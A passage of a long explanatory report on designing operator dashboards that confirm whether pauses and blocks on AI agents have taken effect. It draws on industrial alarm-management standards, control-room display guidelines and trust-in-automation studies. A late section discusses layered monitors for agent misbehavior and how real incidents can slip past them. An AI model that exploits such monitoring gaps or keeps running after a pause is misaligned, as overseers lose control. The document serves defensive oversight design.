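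Kubernetes' separation of spec from status has gaps. The network policy, which can block an agent's connections, has a spec but no status, so it can't show whether any plugin enforces it. Kubernetes also can't observe programs on a machine that stops responding. By default, it marks the machine's readiness as "Unknown" in less than a minute. It may later order those programs deleted, but the order can't reach them, and they may keep running.

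An administrator can force Kubernetes to delete a program's record without waiting for the machine to confirm that the program has stopped. The program may still be running, according to the Kubernetes documentation. If it is, a dashboard that counts only records would show zero copies and falsely report a safe state.

| Dashboard state | Packet utilization standard | XTCE | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
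| Commanded | The ground sends the request. | The ground network transmits the command. | Someone changes the spec. |
| Acknowledged | An acceptance report arrives. | The command is received, accepted or queued. | The controller has processed the current generation. |
| Verified | A completion report arrives, if the post-conditions test the effect. | The "complete" check passes, if it tests the effect. | The status matches the spec. |
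| Failed | A failure report arrives. | A check gives a negative result. | The status still differs from the spec after an allowed time. |
| Stale | No equivalent | No equivalent | A silent machine's readiness becomes "Unknown". |
| Unknown | An expected report is missing. | A check times out. | A condition reads "Unknown". |

The two space schemes have no stale state because they confirm a command once, and controllers then rely on regular readings to notice later changes. A dashboard for agents has to both confirm the command and detect later changes, since an operator may look at a "blocked" label hours after the click.

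### How long a verified state lasts

The expiry timer can be set from the rate at which working blocks stop working. Suppose blocks lapse at a constant rate of r per hour, and let S(t) be the chance that a block still holds t hours after a check found it working. In a very short time dt, the chance that a working block lapses is r dt, so

dS/dt = −rS, which gives S(t) = exp(−rt).

The chance that the block has lapsed is therefore

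P(t) = 1 − exp(−rt).

At r = 0.01 per hour, or one lapse in 100 hours on average, P reaches 4.9% after five hours. Solving for t gives the longest time between checks that keeps the chance below a limit p:

t = −ln(1 − p) ÷ r.

For a limit of 0.1%, t is 0.1 hours, or six minutes. When p is small, t is almost exactly p ÷ r, so a block that lapses ten times as often needs ten times as many checks.

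| Lapse rate per hour | Chance of a lapse after five hours | Longest time between checks for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 39% | 36 seconds |

A company could estimate r by dividing the number of observed lapses by the total hours its blocks have been in force. A short record without lapses is weak evidence of a low rate. At a rate of 0.01 lapses per hour, there would still be no lapses in 300 hours about 5% of the time.

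The formula assumes that the last check was right. If 1 in 970 blocks that pass a check has actually failed, as in the earlier example, the chance of a false label is slightly above 0.1% at the moment of the check and about 0.2% six minutes later. More frequent checks can't bring it below the check's own error rate.

Real lapses are also unlikely to come at a constant rate, because many will probably follow restarts, software updates, permission changes and scheduled jobs. After any such event, the dashboard should change the label to "unknown" and check again, even if the timer has not run out. If a job is due at midnight, it makes sense to add a check shortly afterwards.

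The dashboard should count a result's age from when the measurement was taken, not from when the result appears on the screen. ECSS requires that controllers can determine when the spacecraft took any status reading. If a mail log runs four minutes behind, a result that has just arrived is already four minutes into its six-minute limit.

Checking more often than the expiry time requires is also sensible. If checks run every two minutes and the label expires after six, one missed reply does not make the label stale. But this schedule means 720 checks a day for each block, and each could raise a false alarm.

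### What display standards require

NRC staff use the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020) to review control rooms. Under one guideline, which the NRC traces to the 1981 edition, displays should show the actual status of equipment, rather than its "demand status", wherever the operator's task requires it. Demand information "shows only what is demanded, not what is actually being realized". Every display should identify which of the two it shows.

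The dashboard can still show the order. Under another guideline, the system should give a visible or audible sign that it has received an operator's input. Without one, the operator might keep clicking. A dashboard can meet both guidelines with two lines, such as "Block ordered at 14:00" and "Effect not yet confirmed".

NUREG-0700 also calls for a one-to-one relation between changes in a display and the states they represent. A green dot that could mean either "accepted" or "verified" would break this rule. Operators should be able to look up how the system produces a summary. For a "verified" label, this means being able to open the test result behind it. Where a task depends on how current the information is, the display should include the time.

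Some of the guidelines limit highlighting to about 10% of the displayed information in normal conditions, because it stops attracting attention if it covers much more. So a screen of 40 working blocks should probably show them in plain text and save strong colors for the exceptions. If something important changes while the operator has a detailed page open, a sound or visual cue should prompt the operator to return to the main page.

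The 2020 edition also includes guidance from a separate NRC study of faulty displays and instruments, which drew on experiments, operating experience and past failures. Faulty sensors can make a healthy plant appear disturbed. A dashboard's checks can break in the same way, so when the checking program has an error, the dashboard should show "unknown" rather than "failed".

These guidelines cover power plants, and the NRC did not test them on people who supervise AI agents. Distinguishing an order from its effect should matter just as much for agents, but the 10% figure is only a rule of thumb.

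### One screen over time

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices with three helpers and a nightly job. An operator notices that the agent is paying some invoices twice and presses Pause at 14:00:00. This sends the harness a command to suspend the four running processes and the scheduler a command to cancel the nightly job. A separate program then checks the processes through the operating system and retrieves the list of upcoming runs from the scheduler. The timers have the values given above, and all numbers are illustrative.

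| Time | Event | Summary tile |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The operator presses Pause. | Pause ordered. 0 of 5 confirmed. |
| 14:00:03 | The harness and the scheduler accept the order. | Pause accepted. 0 of 5 confirmed. |
| 14:00:20 | The first checks find three processes suspended and Helper 3 active. The scheduler does not answer. | Pausing. 3 of 5 confirmed. Helper 3 still running. |
| 14:01:00 | The verification timer runs out. The dashboard orders the operating system to end Helper 3's process. | NOT PAUSED. Helper 3 still running. Nightly job not confirmed. |
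| 14:01:25 | A check finds that Helper 3's process is gone. | NOT CONFIRMED. 4 of 5 stopped. Nightly job unknown. |
| 14:03:00 | The scheduler answers, and its list contains no run of the job. | Stopped. 5 of 5 confirmed. Oldest check 14:01:25. |
| 14:22:20 | The checking program crashed at 14:18:00, and its oldest result is now six minutes old. | OUT OF DATE. Main agent last checked at 14:16:20. |

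Opening the tile at 14:01:00 would show the evidence for each part.

| Part | Label | Last check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent, Helpers 1 and 2 | Paused | 14:00:20 | The operating system lists their processes as suspended. |
| Helper 3 | STILL RUNNING. Ending its process now. | 14:00:50 | The operating system lists its process as active. |
| Nightly job | NOT CONFIRMED. Next run due at 00:00. | No result | The scheduler accepted the order at 14:00:03 but has not answered since. |
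| Payment of $4,200 | ALREADY SENT. Pausing will not recall it. | 14:00:20 | The payment service's log shows that it left at 13:59:58. |

The payment has its own line because nothing on this screen can pause it. Without that line, the operator might take "5 of 5 confirmed" to mean that no money had gone missing. The line should stay on the screen after every process has stopped, until someone has asked the bank or the supplier to return the money.

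Helper 3 may also have been preparing a payment when the operating system ended its process. If the log doesn't show whether Helper 3 sent the payment, the screen could show Joshi's wording for interrupted actions, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Sending the payment again without checking could pay the supplier a third time.

At 14:03:00 the tile shows "stopped" instead of "paused" because Helper 3 no longer exists. Pressing Resume would restart the main agent and the other two helpers but not Helper 3, whose unfinished work would need attention.

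Because of the six-minute expiry, the label in the last row changed more than four minutes after the checking program stopped running, although a careful operator could have noticed that the time of the oldest check was no longer advancing. The dashboard could shorten this delay by monitoring the checking program and reporting the first missed check, due at 14:18:20.

### Rules for summary tiles

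A summary tile should take the state of its worst member. If any member has failed, the tile shows a failure. If none has failed but at least one lacks current evidence, the tile shows "not confirmed". It turns green only when every member is verified. An average would mislead, because "80% stopped" sounds reassuring even if the agent still running is the one making payments.

Missing data can turn a dashboard tile green. In many programming languages, the usual test for whether every item in a list is verified returns "true" when the list is empty, because no item fails it. If the agent registry goes offline and the dashboard receives an empty list, the tile could show that every agent has stopped.

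The tile has to get the expected number of members from a source other than the list it is testing, such as a list of running processes and active credentials. If a sixth process appears after the pause, the tile should change from "5 of 5" to "5 of 6" and lose its green color until a check covers the new process.

A tile is also less certain than its individual members. If five blocks each lapse independently at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the chance that at least one has lapsed after six minutes is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.5%. To keep that chance below 0.1%, the dashboard would have to check each block about every 72 seconds.

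The worst-member rule works less well for large groups. Suppose a tile covers 200 agents and each has a 1% chance of lacking current evidence at any moment. If these gaps are independent, the tile will be green only about 13% of the time, and operators may start to ignore it. Relaxing the rule would bring back false-safe displays. A better solution is to use smaller groups based on what the agents can do, with one tile for those that can make payments and another for those that can only read files. Each tile should also list the members that keep it from turning green, so the operator can tell a late check on a harmless agent from a payment agent that is still running.

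## Alarm load when commands and observations disagree

Operators who are busy elsewhere can miss a red tile, so a dashboard needs a mismatch alarm, which sounds when the commanded state and the observed state still differ after an allowed time. For example, it should sound if an operator blocks an agent from sending email and the mail service is still accepting the agent's messages a minute later. A few blocks cause little trouble, but with a few hundred, even accurate checks produce enough false alarms to take up much of an operator's time, and the operator can miss a real failure among them.

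### What counts as an alarm

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem "requiring the operator's attention and response". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a widely used industrial guide, distinguishes alarms from alerts, events and prompts.

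By this definition, "Agent 14 is blocked" is not an alarm, but "Agent 14 sent an email after its block" is one if the operator can act on it, for example by revoking the agent's access. If the dashboard has already revoked the access and verified the result, a log entry is probably enough.

Acknowledging an alarm usually silences the sound and turns a flashing light into a steady one, which stays on until the problem is gone. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with language-model agents, acknowledging an alarm does not change the process state or clear a protective interlock (an automatic safeguard that overrides normal control). A mismatch alarm should work the same way, so clicking it should leave the block's label at "failed". The dashboard also needs a different word for the click, such as "seen", because "acknowledged" already describes a block that a component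 has accepted.

The Three Mile Island accident produced an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) uses a definition in which a flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

### Where the figure of ten comes from

Plants measure their alarm systems mainly against the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the guide EEMUA 191. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, combined the figures from all three into one set of benchmarks, using the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191.

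| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Mix of priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

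The 2024 edition of EEMUA 191 again has tables for average rates, major upsets and long-lasting alarms. It also classifies alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust.

According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. This does not explain the limit of ten alarms, since an operator who needs ten minutes for each one would fall behind long before the tenth.

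The ten-alarm limit goes back at least to the 1999 edition of EEMUA's guide. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, that edition called fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset manageable and more than 20 "hard to cope with". ISA-18.2 later adopted similar values. EEMUA's guide drew heavily on a 1998 report for the HSE, which reviewed how chemical and power companies bought, designed and managed their alarm systems. Such a review can show what operators put up with without testing how many alarms they can handle. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* says suggested limits have typically not been based on empirical research. The limit of ten was therefore an informed judgment, and plants used it for years before anyone published much testing of it.

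Many plants have had far more alarms than recommended. The Energy Institute reproduces figures from Matrikon, a company that sells alarm software, in which petrochemical plants averaged 1,500 alarms a day, compared with a recommended 144. Peaks in different industries ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. Another study, of 37 consoles, found a lower average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes during normal operation, so the results depend a lot on which plants are sampled.

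### Experiments on alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium that includes oil companies and makers of control systems, commissioned Louisiana State University to test the benchmarks. In the first experiment, students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per ten minutes. Some saw the alarms in order of arrival, color-coded by priority, and others saw them grouped by priority.

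The students responded about equally fast at every alarm rate up to 10. At 20 they were significantly slower, though less so with the grouped display, and they kept up with the urgent alarms by neglecting the others. The test was limited because the participants were novices, each rate lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms had high priority, far more than the standards recommend.

In the second experiment, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers received 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour, with the recommended 5% at high priority. Their average time per alarm rose from 19 seconds at the lowest rate to almost 26 seconds at the highest, when a queue began to form. They spent about the same time on high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less on low-priority ones.

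If each alarm occupies the operator for the average time, 15 alarms at 19 seconds each take 285 of the 600 seconds available. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each would take 780 seconds, so a queue would form.

The professionals also did part of the students' test. The two groups performed about equally at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. An experienced operator's advantage may therefore not show when alarms are infrequent. Eighty percent of the professionals preferred the grouped display, although it helped them less than it had helped the students.

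Chemical Processing concludes that the benchmarks are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more. However, the participants had no other work to do, so the result is an upper limit for someone who only answers alarms. It was also measured with 20-second responses, which makes it a poor guide to alarms that take much longer to handle. For example, if a mismatch alarm requires the operator to find a second mailbox, revoke another credential and check the result, and this takes five minutes, two such alarms would fill ten minutes.

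In real control rooms, an alarm may also come after hours of quiet. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) warns that automation can leave operators disengaged during long periods of monitoring, then suddenly make their response critical when it fails. The study examines whether data on operators' behavior can predict if they will respond correctly to an alarm, so that the system can offer help in time. An hour of constant alarms does not test for this disengagement, which may be the more common problem for people supervising agents.

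In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 people sort messages into target alarms and irrelevant ones while also comparing pairs of rotated shapes. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. People detected targets less accurately when messages arrived every second than at the two slower rates. The share of targets made no significant difference.

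The result suggests that removing irrelevant alarms helps mainly by slowing the flow. But with only 15 people at each percentage, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the percentage itself. Even its slowest rate was equivalent to 75 messages in ten minutes, more than seven times the threshold for a flood. People could keep up because each message needed only a click, whereas an operator has to work out what an alarm means and act on it.

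### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire in one unit. Operators shut down most of the refinery but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid flowed into a vessel in that unit through the morning. The vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open.

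Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pipes to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. These pipes were not built for so much liquid. One broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

Staff had faced what the HSE calls a "barrage of alarms" for five hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, about 25 times the rate that defines an alarm flood. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, most of the 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many were only informative, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones. The operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

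Besides the problems with the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control screens also gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have shown that the vessel was filling, whatever the valve's indicator showed.

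A mismatch alarm on the valve might not have helped much, because it would have been one more "high" alarm among hundreds. A dashboard for agents could have the same problem if it adds an accurate alarm for every block without considering how many will sound at once.

The HSE's investigators recommended that safety-critical alarms be easy to distinguish from others and that operators receive no more alarms than they can monitor. They also advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. That last point is a good argument for letting the dashboard automatically revoke access for an agent that can make payments when a block fails. The operator then has to act only if the revocation also fails.

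### False mismatches among 200 blocks

Suppose a dashboard checks 200 blocks once a minute, and 0.1% of checks on working blocks wrongly report a mismatch. If each of these reports raises an alarm, the expected number of false alarms in ten minutes is

200 × 10 × 0.001 = 2.

That comes to 288 a day. A check that is right 99.9% of the time would alone produce twice the target number of alarms.

Real failures are likely to be rarer than false alarms. If each working block lapses at a rate of 0.01 per hour, one of the rates used earlier for the expiry timer, 200 blocks would have about two lapses and 12 false alarms an hour. About six out of seven mismatch alarms would then be false, and operators would have good reason to stop believing them.

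A simple remedy is to raise the alarm only after two failed checks in a row. If the errors are independent, a false mismatch has a 0.1% chance of being repeated a minute later. This would reduce false alarms from two every ten minutes to about one every three and a half days.

Waiting for two failed checks in a row delays the alarm by a minute, during which the script that sends a refund email every ten seconds would send six more. An occasional wrong "pass" delays detection further. If the check misses a failed block 5% of the time, the chance that the first two checks both catch it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

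The errors are often not independent, because whatever caused one may still be there a minute later. For example, if the mail log runs four minutes behind and the dashboard misreads the time on its entries, messages sent before the block could look new at several checks in a row. Let c be the chance that a false mismatch is still present at the next check. Two false mismatches begin every ten minutes, so the number that become alarms is

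2 × c.

The table shows how much depends on c. It assumes two real lapses an hour, each lasting long enough to fail both checks.

| Rule for the alarm | Chance that a false mismatch persists (c) | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | Does not matter | 12 | 86% |
| Two in a row | 0.1%, as with independent errors | 0.012 | 0.6% |
| Two in a row | 10% | 1.2 | 38% |
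| Two in a row | 50% | 6 | 75% |

A company can measure c from its own records by counting how often a mismatch that proved false was still there at the next check. Without that figure, the estimate of one false alarm every few days is a guess.

Errors can also affect many blocks at once. If the checking program's password expires and the dashboard counts each failed login as a mismatch, all 200 checks fail in one minute and again in the next, and the operator gets 200 alarms together. If false alarms arrived independently at two per ten minutes, more than ten would fall in the same ten-minute period only about once in two years, even without the second check. A sudden flood of alarms therefore usually has a common cause. The checking program could be broken, or a tool gateway could have stopped enforcing its rules, in which case many of the blocks may really have failed.

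A second check of a different kind protects better than repeating the first. If the mail log seems to show a new message, the dashboard could probe the account with a test message instead of reading the log again. The probe needs no such delay, since one delivered test message shows that the block has failed.

With the expired password, the dashboard should raise only one alarm, reporting that the checking program cannot log in, while the blocks become "unknown".

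### Ways to reduce the load, and what they can hide

Poor alarms can do more harm than having none. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, warns that alarm floods, false positives and unclear messages can make operation less safe. Plants can reduce the alarm load in several ways, but each removes or delays information that an operator might need.

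According to the IChemE Safety Centre, teams usually start by fixing the few alarms that most often repeat needlessly. If that is not enough, they can carry out a full rationalization, reviewing every alarm and keeping those they can justify. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) advises that operators must be able to believe that every alarm is valid and requires a response. For each mismatch alarm, the team could write down what the operator should do when it sounds, and if no action is needed, the mismatch belongs in the log.

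The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute. Nine alarms caused 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The rate fell by 26%, but the plant still averaged more than seven alarms every ten minutes.

Decisions made during alarm rationalization can hide risks that appear later. Suppose the team decides to only log mismatches for an agent that reads nothing but public web pages. If someone then gives the agent access to payments, a failed block will still only be logged. A change in an agent's permissions should therefore trigger a new review of its alarms.

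When one fault causes many mismatches, the dashboard can group them by cause. "Tool gateway not answering: 50 blocks unconfirmed" is easier to act on than 50 separate alarms. But one of those 50 agents may have a different problem and still be sending payments. An agent should keep its own alarm if there is direct evidence that it is still active, and the alarm should sound again when another agent joins the group.

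Keeping the order in which mismatches arrive is also useful, because the earliest may point to the cause. Stanton and colleagues describe alarm panels on which a new alarm looked like all the others once it was accepted, so operators could no longer see the sequence. Scrolling lists preserved the order, but older alarms could move off the screen.

Some mismatches are normal in particular operating states. If an operator pauses 200 agents at once, and a pause usually takes 90 seconds, a 60-second limit could raise 200 alarms even though the command is working. Industrial plants often suppress certain alarms during start-up and shutdown for the same reason. But a failed block could do the most harm during an emergency pause, so the suppression should have a time limit and cover only late confirmations. Evidence of a new payment should still raise an alarm. EEMUA's guide includes an example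 of a hazard study for suppression, which reviews the plant's operating modes and the alarms that would be suppressed.

Delaying an alarm filters out mismatches that soon correct themselves. For measured values, plants also use a dead band, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. In *OperAItor*, an alarm with a limit L and a margin h starts when the value reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 0.5, a pressure that hovers around 10 without falling below 9.5 produces one alarm instead of a new one each time it returns to 10.

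A block on an agent's access does not produce a reading such as pressure, but a dashboard could raise the alarm after two failed checks in a row and clear it after three successful ones. This rule could miss short lapses, because an agent that regains access for 30 seconds every hour could send messages each time without causing two failed checks in a row. A running count of the agent's messages since the block would reveal them.

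Prioritizing alarms helps the operator choose where to begin, though it doesn't reduce the number of alarms. It works only if few alarms are given high priority. In Matrikon's figures, 35% of actual alarms had high priority, seven times the recommended share. For agents, the priority should probably depend on what the agent could do if the block has failed, and how hard that would be to undo.

Low-priority alarms may wait a long time. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes controls that follow ISA-18.2, which notify staff of critical alarms at any hour but hold non-critical notifications until business hours. That is sensible for a minor fault in a cooling system. But if a dashboard gave low priority to alarms about a job that writes to customers at midnight, an operator whose block on that job had failed would not find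 out until the next morning, after the letters had gone out.

An operator can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides and silences it for a limited time. If an operator shelves a mismatch alarm because the mail log is slow, and the agent then actually regains access, no alarm will sound for the new failure. Shelving should therefore cover only one cause on one block, and the dashboard should keep showing how many alarms are shelved.

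Fewer alarms may not lead to better decisions. In an experiment by Sanquist and Fujita, discussed by Stanton and colleagues, a more advanced display with color coding cut the number of alarms by 80%, but operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Another study found no improvement from a system that used logic to reduce alarms. One possible reason is that the "redundant" alarms had helped operators follow a developing fault, and without them operators had to search for the same information elsewhere.

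These studies suggest that a company should measure how quickly and accurately its operators find a failed block, as well as how many alarms they receive. It should also keep the filtered mismatches one click away. The studies date from the 1980s, and the advanced display differed in more than one way, so they don't show that alarm reduction generally fails.

### Alerts from monitoring AI agents

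The same arithmetic applies when AI companies monitor agents for misbehavior, often with much larger numbers. Suppose a monitor reviews a million agent actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, producing 1,000 false alerts. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts each day for the false alerts alone.

One response to a high alarm load is to add automation between the monitor and the people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with four automated layers before a human responds: classifiers that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

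Suppose the first layer produces the 1,000 false alerts, and each of the other three passes on a tenth of the false alerts it receives. One false alert a day would then reach a person. But if each of those three layers also passes on only 90% of the real incidents it receives, about 27% of the real incidents flagged by the first layer would never reach anyone (1 − 0.9³). These rates are illustrative, and the calculation again assumes independent errors. Layers built on similar models may make the same errors in response to confident wording, as the judges in Advani's experiments did.

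Companies could also let agents respond to mismatch alarms. In *OperAItor*, the alarm system can inform language-model agents as well as human operators, and software would keep up with 30 alarms in ten minutes. But if the agent that sorts the alarms runs in the same harness as the agents it watches, one fault could disable both the block and the response to the block's failure.

A daily total of alerts cannot be compared directly with the plant benchmarks, which count alarms per operator in ten minutes. The comparison also requires the number of people on duty, the number of alerts in the busiest ten minutes, and the share of alerts that software closes before a person sees them. Alerts also take different amounts of work. Someone investigating possible misbehavior may have to read a long record to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. A mismatch alarm reports a narrower finding,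 such as "this account can still send email", so an operator can often act on it at once. For agents that can do serious damage, it makes sense to send a confirmed mismatch straight to a person rather than through several layers of review.

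## How operators come to trust or ignore the display

Accurate alarms and labels help only if operators respond appropriately. Operators who have handled dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one, and they may stop checking whether a block worked if the "blocked" label has always been right. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades, mostly in pilots and students using imperfect warning systems. Research on people who supervise AI agents is newer, and the experiments are small.

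### Trust that fits the display

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the person then does, and it does not always match their trust. For example, an operator may trust a dashboard but be too busy to look at it.

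Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

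An operator's trust can also be right on average but wrong in the details. Suppose "acknowledged" blocks hold 95% of the time and "verified" blocks 99.9%. An operator who trusts both about equally has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because the operator's trust hardly changes when reliability does. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust tracks a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity might trust the mail check but doubt the scheduler check, and trust both less just after a restart.

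Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (how well the automation has worked), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is easy to neglect on a dashboard. For instance, an administrator who thinks Microsoft's Block command shuts an agent down, when it only limits employees' access, will trust the command too much, even if it has never failed. Trust also tends to be more stable when it is based on several of these kinds of information rather than one.

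Hiring suspicious operators may not prevent overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

### Acting on an alarm, and relying on silence

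Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call an operator's tendency to act on an alert "compliance" and the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert "reliance". Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly.

In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right:

Positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ all alarms

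Negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ all silences

In the earlier example of 200 blocks, each hour brought about two real lapses and 12 false alarms. The positive predictive value was therefore 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. A passed check was much more reliable. If 1 in 970 blocks that pass a check has failed, the negative predictive value is about 99.9%. An operator of this dashboard has good reason to doubt the alarms and leave alone the blocks that have none.

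A false-safe display shows no alarm when something is unsafe. Operators who discover one can no longer safely ignore blocks that show no alarm, so they start checking them by hand and have less time for other work. A false alarm mainly affects how operators respond to later alarms. They learn that an alarm may mean nothing, so they answer the next one more slowly or not at all.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two kinds of error have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching for failures on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

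One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One group's aid was perfect, another's missed 32 of the 40 failures, and the third's raised 32 false alarms in the 40 trials without a failure. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of the trials.

| Group | Average response time on trials with a true alert | Score for telling failures from normal readings |
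|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.91 seconds (equivalent trials, without an alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Aid that missed failures | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Aid that raised false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

The score is d′, a standard measure on which zero means guessing.

Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the misses had not hurt their compliance. But their reliance fell. They accepted the aid's silence in only 5% of the trials in which it missed a failure, which means they were watching the gauge themselves. As a result, they tracked less accurately, with an average error of 182 before any failure or alert, compared with about 100 to 130 for the groups with no aid and a perfect aid.

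The false alarms hurt compliance, as expected. Students took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, and they still agreed with 35% of the false alerts. Their tracking also suffered, with an average error of 243, even though they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert came because this aid's silence was always correct. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust the whole aid.

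*On the relation between reliance and compliance in an aided visual scanning task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) later varied both predictive values and found that compliance was relatively stable and unaffected by irrelevant information. This fits the finding that misses did not reduce compliance.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their evidence is strongest for the gauge task, since the difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

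The ranking may not apply to agents. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether their answer was right. A person supervising agents gets no such feedback. A false-safe display can go undiscovered for weeks, while the lack of warnings seems to confirm that the system works. The operator keeps relying on the display too much until someone discovers the failure, and by then the agent may have sent thousands of emails.

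### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people using none. They estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to help. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

The threshold is approximate. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies, and estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people detect signals but a 60% reliable aid did not, which is consistent with either figure.

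Reliability here means the share of all judgments that are right, including judgments that nothing is wrong, so a poor alarm can look good. Rein and colleagues asked whether a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. Its reliability was above their whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the program had correctly not warned about, and below the interval when they counted none of them.

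The dashboard with 200 blocks would have the same problem. About 99.9% of its checks are right, far above any proposed threshold, but most of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues could not establish a similar threshold for positive predictive value from the available studies. A reliability of 99.9% therefore doesn't ensure that operators will take the alarms seriously.

### Showing how certain the display is

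Showing operators how far to trust each result can improve their calibration. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an automated aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence change during the flight. Those who saw the changes had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working.

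A dashboard could do something similar by showing the age of the last check and the kind of evidence behind it. An operator learns more about a particular block from "Email refused one minute ago" than from "our checks are 99.9% accurate".

A related study by Sarter suggests that the form of the message also matters. Pilots handled icing better with accurate information from an aid than with no aid, but worse when the information was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when the display gave instructions than when it showed the condition of the aircraft. By analogy, "this account can still send email" may be safer than "revoke access now", because an operator can check the first message against other evidence before acting.

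People do not always make good use of an aid's confidence estimates. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a yes-or-no judgment in each trial and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was fairly accurate, with a d′ of 3, or about 93% correct if it favored neither kind of error. Participants still combined its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. The pilots could watch confidence change over time and see how the aircraft responded, which may explain why the information helped them more.

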